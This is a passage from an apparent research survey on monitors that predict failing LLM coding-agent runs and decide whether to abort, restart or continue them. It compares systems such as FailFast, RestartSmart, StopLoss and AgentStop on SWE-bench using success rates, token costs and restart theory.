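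Rollback can also work when the alarms are reliable. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, the system returned flagged runs to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and continued from there. This rescued 45% of the failures, compared with 16% for sampling again, and raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. The paper's rule-based check, which recomputed totals from the tools' results, raised no false alarms in 63 good runs. The agents were small and most of the faults were planted, so real failures may be harder to detect and repair.

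The step limit probably affected the ALFWorld result as well. Qwen-3-8B had 15 steps and succeeded 5.8% of the time. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, gave the larger Qwen3-14B up to 49 turns, and it completed 81% of a selected set of ALFWorld tasks, so agents don't have to fail most of the time on this benchmark. Under a tight limit, each detour caused by an intervention also uses up a larger share of the agent's steps.

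Xiao and colleagues measured rescues and disruptions more cleanly, by branching each run from the same state with and without an intervention, with randomness in the model's choices switched off. The intervention made the agent look at its surroundings again. Among 106 tasks, it rescued 17 and disrupted 10 when the agent had been shown outdated information, but rescued 2 and disrupted 6 when the information was correct. A policy trained on these pairs to intervene selectively raised success on other tasks from 70.3% to 73.3%, with 11 rescues and 2 disruptions in 300 runs.

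In *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, a review of 348 studies, Zhang and Chang (2026) conclude that the evidence does not show that accurate monitoring is harmful in general. They point out that the critic's ROC-AUC and the agents' success rates come from different samples. A proper test would vary only the rule that triggers the intervention and count the runs rescued and ruined under each rule.

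Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, came close to such a test on ALFWorld. They replayed runs to the same point and tried each option from there: continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. Among the runs most likely to fail, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the failure score did not distinguish between these cases. They trained two monitors with the same features and model, one to predict failure and the other to predict the value of handing over. The average loss compared with the best choice in hindsight was 0.513 for the first and 0.094 for the second. In a live test with 300 new tasks and GPT-5.4 as the expert, a monitor that predicted failure handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A monitor trained on the outcomes of each option handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. Handing over every task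 led to a 40% success rate.

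## Stopping and restarting coding agents early

The critic in *The Intervention Paradox* left agents in the same conversation, but Wang and colleagues' system ends the whole attempt. Its first component, FailFast, watches a coding agent and aborts runs that it predicts will fail. If the operator wants another try, the second component, RestartSmart, starts a new run with an empty conversation and offers it the code edits from the aborted run.

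Wang and colleagues tested both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects on GitHub, with hidden tests that check whether a fix works. The agent worked by typing commands and had up to 100 steps per issue. They ran every issue 11 times, trained the monitor on 350 issues, used 50 for validation and kept 100 for testing. The results below cover five runs of each test issue, or 500 runs.

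### FailFast's inputs, training and alarm rule

FailFast is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. It reads the issue, the agent's last eight steps and the most recent step that changed the code, up to 4,096 tokens in total. It doesn't need hidden states or token probabilities, so it can also monitor closed models.

If the monitor learned only from final outcomes, every step of a failed run would carry the same label, including the useful ones. Wang and colleagues therefore added a measure of progress. They replayed each run's commands in a fresh copy of the project, extracted the code changes made so far, and ran the tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The share of these tests that pass, *f*, starts at 0 and can change only when the agent edits the code. They also paired successful and failed runs of the same issue at about the same stage,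 to teach the monitor differences that don't come from the issue itself. The training loss is

*L* = BCE(*s*, *y*) + 0.5 × BCE(*f̂*, *f*) + 0.25 × [−log σ(*s*₊ − *s*₋)].

BCE is the usual penalty for wrong probabilities, *s* is the monitor's score for eventual success, *y* is the actual outcome, and *f̂* is the monitor's estimate of *f*. The last term is small when the score of the successful run in a pair, *s*₊, is higher than that of the failed run, *s*₋.

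Training on intermediate tests helped mainly when false alarms had to be rare. For agents built on Qwen3.5-9B, it raised the share of failing runs caught from 35.5% to 41.7% when false positives were capped at 5%, but lowered that share from 72.2% to 70.3% when the cap was 25%. A monitor with 4 billion parameters did no better than the small one.

The alarm rule requires repeated evidence.

1. Ignore the first 20 steps.
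2. After each later step, combine the success score, the estimate of *f* and the step number into a probability of failure.
3. Count a vote whenever this probability exceeds a threshold.
4. Abort the run when the votes reach a set total or, in another version of the rule, when a set number come in a row.

Wang and colleagues searched over thresholds and vote counts for the rule that catches the most failing runs within the false-positive budget. They chose the rule using the monitor's predictions for the evaluation runs themselves, so the actual false-positive rates fall just below each budget. When they chose the rule on some issues and tested it on others, the results were nearly the same. Unlike E-valuator, however, this method gives no statistical guarantee that the false-positive rate will stay within the budget.

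### Tokens saved by aborting

Wang and colleagues compared FailFast with *AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier monitor designed for agents running on a user's own computer. On a laptop, failed coding runs used about 3,000 milliwatt-hours on average, twice as much as successful ones and about 3% of a large battery. AgentStop uses each step's length, its overlap with the previous step, and the probabilities of its ten least likely tokens. A set of small decision trees uses these figures to make one prediction per run, at a step chosen in advance.

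With a 30-billion-parameter coding model, AgentStop's check at step 5 cut wasted energy by 18% to 19% and lost less than 5% of the successful runs. Pham and colleagues count the energy of a stopped run as waste if the run would have succeeded, so a monitor that stops too many of these runs can increase total waste. The 5% limit was easy to meet in absolute terms because the agent solved only 94 of 500 issues, and 5% of 94 is fewer than five runs. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model answering questions from the web, AgentStop's predictions were no better than guessing.

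For the comparison, Wang and colleagues trained AgentStop on the same runs as FailFast and let it check at any step. They also tested a rule that uses only the number of steps. The table gives the share of all tokens saved at a 5% false-positive budget.

| Agent's model | FailFast | AgentStop | Step count only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.7% | 10.2% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
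| Gemma4-31B | 14.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.0% | – | 12.0% |

AgentStop could not run on Gemini because Gemini does not provide token probabilities. FailFast was trained only on runs of Qwen3.6-27B, and Wang and colleagues adjusted only its alarm rule for the other models, so much of what it learned must apply across models. Running FailFast added less than 1% to the computation.

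On Qwen3.6-27B, FailFast stopped 67 of the 500 runs. Of these, 51 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded, so the number of solved issues fell from 333 to 317. Step counting alone achieved more than half of FailFast's saving on every model. On Qwen3.5-9B, all three monitors caught about 35% of the failing runs, and FailFast saved more only because it caught them sooner.

Some of FailFast's accuracy also comes from recognising hard issues. When Wang and colleagues removed the agent's recent steps from the input and left only the issue text, the monitor still caught 56.3% of failing runs on Qwen3.6-27B at a 25% budget, compared with 68.3% when it had both. The issue text is available to an operator before the run uses any tokens.

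### Restarting with the old edits

An aborted run may have come close to a fix, and restarting from scratch discards that work. But an agent that reads the record of an earlier run can inherit its drift, and in Wang and colleagues' experience even a written summary of the first attempt kept the new agent on the old line of reasoning. RestartSmart therefore gives the new agent the code from the first attempt but not the reasoning behind it.

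1. After the alarm, wait for the agent's next edit, then stop once five steps pass without another.
2. Save the changes to the project's existing files, leaving out any files the agent created.
3. Start a new run on a clean copy of the project, with no earlier conversation and a full new budget.
4. Offer the saved changes as an *overlay*, which the agent can inspect, apply or remove with a simple command.

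The overlay starts switched off. The prompt explains that the earlier attempt "was judged unlikely to finish" and that its edits may be right, incomplete or misguided. It tells the agent to reproduce the fault first, then apply the overlay and see whether it helps.

In the restart experiments, each model had a monitor trained on its own runs. Wang and colleagues compared the overlay with a *cold restart*, which begins a new run with nothing saved. The table gives the share of issues solved and, in brackets, the extra tokens used compared with running the agent once without a monitor.

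| Agent's model | False-positive budget | No monitor | Cold restart | Restart with overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10% | 48.2% | 50.8% (+12.1%) | 52.2% (+36.9%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25% | 48.2% | 49.8% (+12.1%) | 52.0% (+39.2%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10% | 66.6% | 67.2% (+17.8%) | 69.8% (+30.3%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25% | 66.6% | 66.8% (+18.2%) | 71.8% (+43.8%) |
| Gemma4-31B | 10% | 62.2% | 64.0% (+7.2%) | 65.2% (+20.5%) |
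| Gemma4-31B | 25% | 62.2% | 63.6% (+9.8%) | 65.2% (+36.9%) |

The largest gain, 5.2 points, has a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.6. All six overlay results were significantly better than no monitor, but the overlay was significantly better than a cold restart only on Qwen3.6-27B. These tests treat the 500 runs as independent, but the runs cover only 100 issues, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

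### What the false alarms cost

The results on Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% budget show how a system can tolerate so many false alarms. FailFast raised an alarm on 38.8% of runs, and 58.8% of those alarms were correct, so 22.8% of all runs had true alarms and 16.0% had false ones.

| | Alarms | After a cold restart | After a restart with overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would have failed | 114 runs | 23 rescued (20.2%) | 33 rescued (28.9%) |
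| Would have succeeded | 80 runs | 22 lost (27.5%) | 7 lost (8.8%) |
| Net change in solved issues | | +1 | +26 |

In 500 runs, one more solved issue is 0.2 points and 26 more are 5.2 points, which matches the reported success rates. The general calculation is

change = alarm rate × (precision × share rescued − (1 − precision) × share lost).

For the cold restart, this is 0.388 × (0.588 × 0.202 − 0.412 × 0.275) ≈ 0.002. For the overlay, it is 0.388 × (0.588 × 0.289 − 0.412 × 0.088) ≈ 0.052.

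If the operator had aborted these runs without restarting them, all 80 good runs would have been lost and the success rate would have dropped to 50.6%. With the overlay, the monitor still interrupted 24% of the good runs, but only 2.1% of the good runs ended in failure. The false-positive rate is therefore a poor measure of the harm alarms cause when interrupted runs are restarted.

The same figures show how accurate the alarms need to be. Restarting raises the success rate when precision exceeds

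share lost / (share lost + share rescued),

which has the same form as the threshold for recovery and disruption. The result is 58% for the cold restart and 23% for the overlay, assuming that the shares rescued and lost stay the same as precision changes. FailFast's precision of 58.8% was barely enough for one and more than double what the other required.

Cold restarts also indirectly test whether the alarms detect hard issues or problems with the individual attempt. If FailFast recognised only hard issues, a new attempt at a flagged issue would succeed about as often as the old one would have. The results nearly match this, since 80 of the 194 flagged runs would have succeeded if left alone and 81 succeeded after a cold restart. The test is imprecise because 45 outcomes changed, and chance alone could easily shift the balance by six or seven runs. Cold restarts brought small gains in all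 six comparisons, so the alarms may also reflect something about the individual attempt.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested this directly with a monitor adapted from FailFast. They trained it on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same issue, but without intermediate tests. It scored each run once, after 20,000 tokens. Across 32,406 attempts, its ROC-AUC within issues was 0.50, no better than chance. FailFast can wait longer and combine evidence from many steps, which might help a little. In the study's largest collection, a simpler predictor's ROC-AUC rose from chance at 20,000 tokens to 0.54 at 40,000 and 0.56 at 60,000.

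Most of the improvement on Qwen3.6-27B must therefore come from the overlay. It may save the new agent from finding the fault again, or it may already contain a finished fix. RestartSmart lets the old run continue past the alarm until its edits settle. When Wang and colleagues cut the run off at the alarm instead, restarts lost 15 of the 80 good runs rather than 7. Submitting the saved edits unchanged, as a control, would show how much the second run contributes.

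The overlay also uses more computation than the cold restart, so part of its advantage could come from the additional tokens. On Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% budget, solving 26 more issues took as many tokens as 219 average runs, or about eight runs per additional issue. Wang and colleagues point out that this total is still much less than running every issue twice.

### Live feedback from a stronger model

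Wang and colleagues tested an alternative to restarting called SWE-PRM, in which a stronger model watches the run and gives the agent feedback. Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues' code for the system was not public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper, using Claude Sonnet 4 to give the feedback. The system cost 12 to 15 cents per task and had no setting to limit false alarms.

| Agent's model | Success without feedback | Success with feedback | Failing runs rescued | Good runs ruined |
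|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% | 63 of 259 (24%) | 42 of 241 (17%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% | 24 of 167 (14%) | 40 of 333 (12%) |
| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.0% | 40 of 189 (21%) | 36 of 311 (12%) |

The feedback helped the weakest agent about as much as restarting did, and made the strongest one worse. None of the changes was significant at the 5% level, though two had p-values of 0.050 and 0.060.

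Wang and colleagues suggest that intrusive advice disrupts the coherent reasoning of strong models. The counts only partly support this. Feedback ruined a smaller share of good runs on Qwen3.6-27B than on Qwen3.5-9B. The overall result was still worse on Qwen3.6-27B because it had more good runs to lose and the feedback rescued fewer of its failures.

### Cost per retained solve

Aborting without a restart always gives up some successes, so the number of tokens saved can be misleading. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, propose *cost per retained solve*, which divides everything spent on running and monitoring the agent by the number of tasks it still solves. Let *g* be the share of the running cost that aborts avoid, *m* the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running cost, and *r* the share of good runs stopped, which they call the false-kill rate. Compared with no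 monitor, the cost per retained solve changes by the factor

(1 − *g* + *m*) / (1 − *r*).

The monitor lowers this cost only if *g* > *m* + *r*.

StopLoss reads the step number and the last three actions with their results. It uses models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on finished runs to respond with "CONTINUE", "DELIVER" or "ABORT". At step 5 and every three steps after that, the monitor computes the probability of "ABORT" without generating text and averages it over five separately trained copies of the model. It stops the run if the average reaches a threshold. Liang and colleagues set the threshold from the highest score in each of a group of successful runs, as E-valuator does, aiming to stop at most 5% of successful runs.

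They tested it on SWE-bench Verified and on part of SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, with two commercial models as agents.

| Tasks and agent | Good runs stopped | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per retained solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 27.8% | 43.5% | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 19.8% | −30.6% |

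The false-kill rate of 27.8% is more than five times the target, even though the monitor ranked runs about equally well on both sets of tasks. The threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna came from 90 successful runs on a third collection. Successful runs were longer on Pro than on Verified, with a median of 16 steps compared with 13, so the monitor had more chances to stop them. The scores of successful runs may also have shifted. One successful run on Verified scored 0.955, above the threshold of 0.876, at step 20, when the agent was struggling with an unresponsive terminal but would have gone on to complete its task.

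On Pro with GPT-5.6 Luna, total spending fell by about 45%, but the number of solved tasks fell from 144 to 104. Whether that counts as a saving depends on what the 40 lost solutions were worth. FailFast involves a similar tradeoff. On Qwen3.6-27B, aborting at the 5% budget lowers tokens per solved issue by 16%. Aborting at the 25% budget lowers them by 33%, but the agent solves 253 issues instead of 333. Restarting with the overlay at the 25% budget raises tokens per solved issue by a third but solves the most issues, so an operator who needs the fixes would choose it.

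Cost per retained solve is more useful for comparing monitors that stop similar numbers of good runs. Liang and colleagues used general-purpose language models as judges on the same excerpts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs on Verified, Claude Opus 5 was the best judge of which would fail, with a ROC-AUC of 0.747 against StopLoss's 0.561. It avoided 16.0% of the running cost and lost 4.3% of the good runs. But its checks cost 44.9% of the original running cost, so the cost per retained solve rose by 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol's checks on Verified cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 it cost to run all the tasks to the end.

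StopLoss cost less per retained solve than every judge in all four settings. The cost comparison does not include a plain step limit, which was a strong competitor to FailFast. The 4.5% saving on Verified also comes from very few runs. With GPT-5.6 Luna, StopLoss correctly stopped eight failing runs in the full set of Verified tasks, and three of them accounted for two thirds of the cost avoided.

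### Asking the agent whether it will finish

An agent could also judge its own chances, which would make training a monitor unnecessary. For *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant. The tasks were fixing GitHub issues, searching for information, solving Sokoban puzzles and managing a simulated warehouse. The researchers then replayed each run turn by turn and asked the same model how much more of its budget it would need. The model had to give a range or answer "impossible".

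The models were too optimistic, and on every kind of task, each one underestimated more often than it overestimated. In failed runs, they still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Most of the warnings came in the last fifth of the run, when stopping could save little.

Lin and colleagues nevertheless found that stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. The saving was largest for GPT-5.2 Instant, which gave up on 124 of 215 failing runs. In successful runs, it wrongly answered "impossible" 6.6% of the times it was asked. Claude Opus 4.7 gave up less often, on 62 of 169 failing runs, and its error rate in successful runs was 2.2%.

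These error rates are per answer, not per run. Since one "impossible" ends the run, the share of good runs stopped can be considerably higher. The savings leave out the tokens used to ask the question at every turn. They were largest on the GitHub issues and in the warehouse simulation, where Lin and colleagues had set the targets and budgets so that half the tasks could not succeed. "Impossible" means impossible within the budget, so the agent may be right to give that answer on a task it would solve with more tokens. StopLoss and FailFast instead aim to predict whether the fix will work at all.

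### Agents that keep working after the fix

Coding agents also waste tokens in runs that succeed. Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, saved the code after every step of an agent's run and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version. If the code first passes at step *F* and the agent stops at step *S*, the *termination lag* is *S* − *F* steps, or (*S* − *F*)/*S* of the run. An agent that fixes the fault at step 30 and stops at step 48 has a lag of 18 steps, or 37.5% of the run.

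The table shows medians for successful runs on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent's model | First correct version | Steps after it | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Step 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Step 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Step 9 | 10 | 54% |

GPT-6 Luna continued for a median of 6 steps, or 36% of the run. Its first edit was correct in 80% of the runs that ever reached a correct fix, compared with 38% for Seed-OSS-36B on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

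Agents spent 48% to 63% of the later steps on verification, such as running tests, and another 15% to 29% on looking through the project. An agent can't see the hidden tests, so it has to do some of this work to find out whether its fix is correct. A monitor would need the same information to stop the agent at exactly the right step, so the figures are an upper limit on the possible saving. A wrong fix can also look finished. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the agent reported that its own tests passed and that it was ready to finish, but the fix failed the benchmark's tests.

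Letting an agent continue can also undo a correct fix. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, the agent later broke it and submitted failing code. Laguna-XS.2 did this in 8% of such runs on a set of issues in nine programming languages. In another 31%, it broke the fix but repaired it before the end of the run.

Monitors that treat a long run as a sign of failure can stop an agent that has already solved the task. For Laguna-XS.2 on Verified, the median successful run lasted 95 steps, although the code was correct by step 38. A limit of 60 steps would abort many of these runs after the fix was in place. The operator can preserve the fix by testing or submitting the current code instead of discarding it. RestartSmart's overlay similarly lets the new agent check the old fix and keep it.

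## When restarting beats continuing

A restart helps only if a fresh attempt has a better chance than the attempt it replaces. Computer scientists studied this choice long before language models, for *Las Vegas algorithms*. Their answers are always correct, but they make random choices, so one run may take far longer than another. Suppose half of an algorithm's runs finish after ten seconds and the other half never finish. A user who waits on a single run may wait forever, but restarting every ten seconds gives an answer after 20 seconds on average.

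Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, proved that when the user knows the distribution of running times, always restarting at the same well-chosen cutoff gives the shortest possible average time. For unknown distributions, they devised a schedule with cutoffs of 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in some fixed unit of time. If the best cutoff gives an average time of ℓ, this schedule's average time is at most on the order of ℓ log ℓ.

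*From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) applies the schedule to a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proposes and refines heuristics. A single series of 160 rounds came close to the best mix of short and long searches, which needed 4.6 times as many rounds and could be identified only in hindsight. But when the schedule's unit was a single round, most of the budget went to one-round searches, and the cost rose to 2.8 times the optimum.

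### When the chance of finishing falls

The *hazard* is the chance that an attempt finishes at the next step, given that it hasn't finished yet. If λᵤ is the hazard at step *u*, an attempt that has already run for *t* steps finishes within the next *r* steps with probability

1 − (1 − λₜ₊₁)(1 − λₜ₊₂) … (1 − λₜ₊ᵣ).

Let the hazard λₜ be the chance that an attempt finishes at step t if it hasn't finished earlier. The chance of finishing within the next k steps is one minus the product of (1 − λ) over those steps, which begin at λ₁ for a fresh attempt and at λₜ₊₁ for one that has already run t steps. If the hazard is constant, the two chances are equal and restarting makes no difference. Suppose instead that the hazard is 20% at each of the first five steps and 2% afterwards. An attempt that is unfinished after five steps has a 10% chance of finishing in the next five, while a fresh attempt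 has a 67% chance. If the hazard rises from 2% to 20% instead, these chances are swapped and restarting is a mistake.

The hazard can fall even if no attempt gets worse over time. Attempts that start well finish sooner, so the ones still running are increasingly those that started badly. For a coding agent, though, the hazard usually starts near zero, because the agent has to read the project before it can fix anything. After a restart, it has to read the project again.

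Luby and colleagues' guarantee doesn't help much with a fixed budget, because it concerns the average time to finish when there is no deadline. Jain and Vedam point out that no cutoff shorter than the budget is always safe. If every attempt would succeed one step after the cutoff, restarting at the cutoff prevents any attempt from succeeding. But if attempts succeed either exactly at the cutoff or never, restarting is better than continuing, provided the budget covers at least two attempts.

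### Identical histories, opposite decisions

A monitor may be unable to tell which of these cases it faces. Suppose an agent has made several calls to its model without solving the task, and the budget allows one more. Jain and Vedam compare two possibilities:

- Every attempt succeeds at exactly the next call. Continuing is certain to work, and a fresh attempt has no time to finish.
- An attempt succeeds at its first call with probability *s*, and otherwise never. The current attempt is hopeless, so a restart is the only chance.

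The history can be the same in both cases, so no rule based only on the history can make the right choice in both. If a monitor chooses at random and continues with probability *α*, its success rate falls short of the best achievable by 1 − *α* in the first case and *sα* in the second. The larger of these losses is smallest when they are equal, at *α* = 1/(1 + *s*), where both are *s*/(1 + *s*). When *s* is 0.8, the loss is 44 percentage points, and a better classifier reading the same text could not reduce it. Knowing how long this agent usually takes on this kind of task would help.

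### What an alarm is worth

Jain and Vedam give a formula that combines a monitor's error rates with the chances of success from continuing and from restarting. It applies to one agent's runs on one task that are still going when the monitor decides. In the formula, *q* is the share of these runs that would succeed if left alone, and *s* is the chance that a clean restart succeeds with the remaining budget. As before, τ is the monitor's recall and φ is its false-positive rate.

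The failing runs make up 1 − *q* of the total. The monitor restarts a share τ of them, and a share *s* of those restarts succeed, which gains (1 − *q*)τ*s*. The other runs make up *q* of the total. The monitor restarts a share φ of them, and a share 1 − *s* of those restarts fail, which costs *q*φ(1 − *s*). The runs without an alarm end as they would have anyway. Therefore

gain = (1 − *q*)τ*s* − *q*φ(1 − *s*),

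which is positive only if

*s* > *q*φ / ((1 − *q*)τ + *q*φ).

The denominator is the share of all runs that the monitor stops, and the numerator is the share it stops by mistake, so the right-hand side is the share of alarms that are false, or 1 minus the precision. If a third of the alarms are false, more than a third of the restarts have to succeed for restarting to beat continuing. The formula also splits each of the two rates from *The Intervention Paradox* into the factors that determine it. For a clean restart, the recovery rate is τ*s* and the disruption rate is φ(1 − *s*).

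In Jain and Vedam's example, *q* is 0.5, τ is 0.9 and φ is 0.1, so the monitor classifies 90% of runs correctly. The gain is 0.45*s* − 0.05(1 − *s*), or 0.5*s* − 0.05.

| Chance that a restart succeeds (*s*) | Gain with this monitor | Gain from restarting every run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 points | −50 points |
| 0.1 | 0 | −40 points |
| 0.5 | +20 points | 0 |
| 0.8 | +35 points | +30 points |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row, so you can't tell from its accuracy whether restarting helps. The last column shows that the monitor contributes little to the largest gain. At *s* = 0.8, an operator who ignored the monitor and restarted every run would gain 30 of the 35 points, and one with a perfect monitor would gain 40.

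A perfect monitor beats the better of two simple policies, restarting every run or restarting none, by the smaller of (1 − *q*)*s* and *q*(1 − *s*). With *q* at 0.5, this advantage peaks at 25 percentage points when *s* = 0.5. It falls to zero as *s* approaches 0 or 1, because the same action is then right for almost every run.

### Why pooling tasks breaks the formula

The derivation assumes that a restart's outcome is independent of the alarm and of how the original attempt would have ended. This assumption is reasonable when one agent makes separate attempts at the same task, but it doesn't hold when an operator pools easy and hard tasks, because most alarms then come from hard tasks, where restarts also tend to fail.

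Suppose an agent succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts at easy tasks and 5 of 50 attempts at hard tasks. A monitor detects only difficulty, so it stops every attempt at a hard task and no others. It catches 45 of the 50 failing runs and stops 5 of the 50 good ones, the same error rates as in Jain and Vedam's example. If a fresh attempt at each task is as likely to succeed as the original, restarts succeed half the time across all tasks, and the formula predicts a gain of 20 points. But the monitor restarts only hard tasks, where 5 of the 50 new attempts succeed, as many as before, so the true gain is zero.

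Jain and Vedam avoid this error by estimating *q* and *s* separately for each task before averaging. The formula also stays exact for a mixture of tasks if *s* is the success rate of the restarted runs alone, which is 10% here. Measuring that rate requires restarting flagged runs. So does measuring the success rate of restarts that reuse earlier work, as RestartSmart's do, because the new attempt then depends on the old one.

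### One cutoff, two models

Jain and Vedam examined these quantities in 194 runs of a coding agent on 19 SWE-bench Verified issues from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. After each action, a program outside the agent's workspace ran the hidden tests, so they could identify exactly when each fix first worked.

In the initial experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash each attempted seven issues five times, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. Jain and Vedam used these records to calculate what would have happened if they had restarted every unsolved attempt after a fixed number of calls. For Luna, the best cutoff was 16 calls, which leaves 14 for the new attempt.

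| Model | One attempt of 30 calls | Restart after 16 calls | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.86% | 85.14% | +2.29 points | 0 to +6.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.57% | 26.29% | −42.29 points | −69.14 to −17.71 |

Luna's successful attempts all finished within 16 calls, while many of DeepSeek's needed 20 to 30. An attempt still unsolved after 16 calls was therefore a bad sign for Luna but normal for DeepSeek. This resembles the example of identical histories, with the model determining which case applies.

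Luna's gain comes from a single run. On one issue, four of the five attempts had succeeded by the ninth call and the fifth never succeeded. Restarting that fifth attempt would succeed four times out of five, which adds 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5, or 2.29 points. On the other six issues, the cutoff made no difference. When Jain and Vedam chose the cutoff using six issues and applied it to the seventh, Luna lost 7.3 points on average.

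The gain also did not appear on new issues. Luna solved seven of them in every attempt by call 15, so the cutoff never triggered. On five harder ones, it succeeded once in 25 attempts, at call 23, and the cutoff would have prevented that success. Over all 19 issues, restarting after 16 calls gave 68.21%, compared with 68.42% without restarts.

Restarting an attempt that has already broken down doesn't require a monitor to predict anything. On four hard issues, Jain and Vedam allowed Luna 60 calls, but 17 of 20 attempts ended early after three incorrectly formatted tool calls in a row. Starting again with the unused calls raised the estimated success rate from 5% to 9%.

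They also tried clearing the conversation after such a breakdown while keeping the agent's edits. The agent no longer stopped early, but it succeeded in none of 20 attempts, compared with one of 20 without the clearing. It also cost 57% more. RestartSmart makes the old edits optional, so this result doesn't contradict its gains.

### Certifying a decision, or abstaining

Jain and Vedam propose a test of whether an operator should restart a run for a particular issue at a particular point. The test needs only recorded runs.

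1. For one issue and one decision point, estimate *q* from the attempts still going at that point. Estimate *s* as the share of all attempts that succeed within the number of calls that would remain.
2. Compute a confidence interval for each estimate, wide enough to keep the chance of any error across the whole set of comparisons at 5%.
3. If the whole interval for *s* lies above the interval for *q*, return "restart". If it lies below, return "continue".
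4. If the intervals overlap, return "abstain".

"Abstain" means the data don't show whether restarting or continuing is better. It doesn't mean that the two are equally good or that continuing is safer, although an operator will usually let the run continue because they have no reason to stop it.

Jain and Vedam applied the test to 130 of their runs at six decision points, which gave 156 comparisons. In 103 of these, at least one attempt was still going, and the test abstained on all 103. It could not have done otherwise with only five attempts per issue. Even if all five fresh attempts had succeeded and all five continuations had failed, the intervals of 15% to 100% and 0% to 85% would have overlapped. With an equally perfect split, the test would have needed at least 14 attempts of each kind to reach a decision. The result therefore shows how much data such a certificate requires, but it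 is not evidence about whether restarts work. Jain and Vedam call five runs per issue too sparse for their rule. The large loss on DeepSeek is still clear because it combines evidence from all seven issues.

### Restarts in 147,002 recorded runs

Srinivasan and colleagues, who had far more data, replayed runs from four combinations of model and agent software under a shared limit of 75,000 tokens. If a monitor stopped a run at 20,000 tokens, they replaced it with another recorded attempt at the same issue, which counted as a success only if it had solved the issue within the remaining 55,000 tokens. The monitor restarted the lowest-scoring half of the active runs. For comparison, the researchers restarted a random half.

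| Agent and model | Continue every run | Restart the lower-scoring half | Restart a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Continuing was better in every row, by 4.6 to 8.1 points. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated the comparison with other token limits and thresholds, and continuing solved more issues with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 cases. Their monitors could not distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same issue, so each restart replaced an average attempt with another that had 20,000 fewer tokens available.

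With SWE-agent, the monitor still beat random restarts by 1.98 points. Srinivasan and colleagues split this difference exactly, attributing 1.75 points to the choice of which issues to restart and 0.24 to the choice among attempts at the same issue. The monitor restarted mostly hard issues, so it discarded fewer runs that would have succeeded. It was harmful, but it would have looked useful if compared only with random restarts.

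### Restarts in mathematics

Bulut made the same comparison in mathematical reasoning, without tools or files, by cutting off traces from a small model, Ministral-3 3B, and either continuing them or starting again with the same total number of tokens. Continuing did better in all nine exact comparisons, by a median of 31 percentage points. But these traces were selected because their continuations had already succeeded at least three quarters of the time, so the result mainly shows that good partial work is worth keeping and doesn't establish that doubtful traces are worth continuing.

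Fresh attempts with a larger budget reached the same success threshold in 11 of 13 cases, so the partial traces mostly saved tokens and seldom led to solutions that a new attempt could not find. But a larger budget doesn't help every model. Among the problems that Ministral-3 didn't solve almost immediately, the share it could solve from scratch rose from 0% to 79% as the budget grew from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. For Gemma 4 E4B, the share stayed at 10% to 12%, so neither continuing nor restarting would have helped much.

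*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) compares restarting with continuing in larger models. At seven checkpoints, it measures how many fewer trials each policy solves because it chose the worse action for the next block of reasoning.

| Model | Always continue | Always restart |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 |
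| Average | 4.30 | 2.13 |

Restarting looks twice as good as continuing on average, but almost all of that advantage comes from Muse Spark. For the other three models combined, continuing is slightly better. A method that predicts the better action at each checkpoint lost 1.50 trials on average, compared with 1.79 for always using whichever single action turned out better for each model.

### Restarts from measured points

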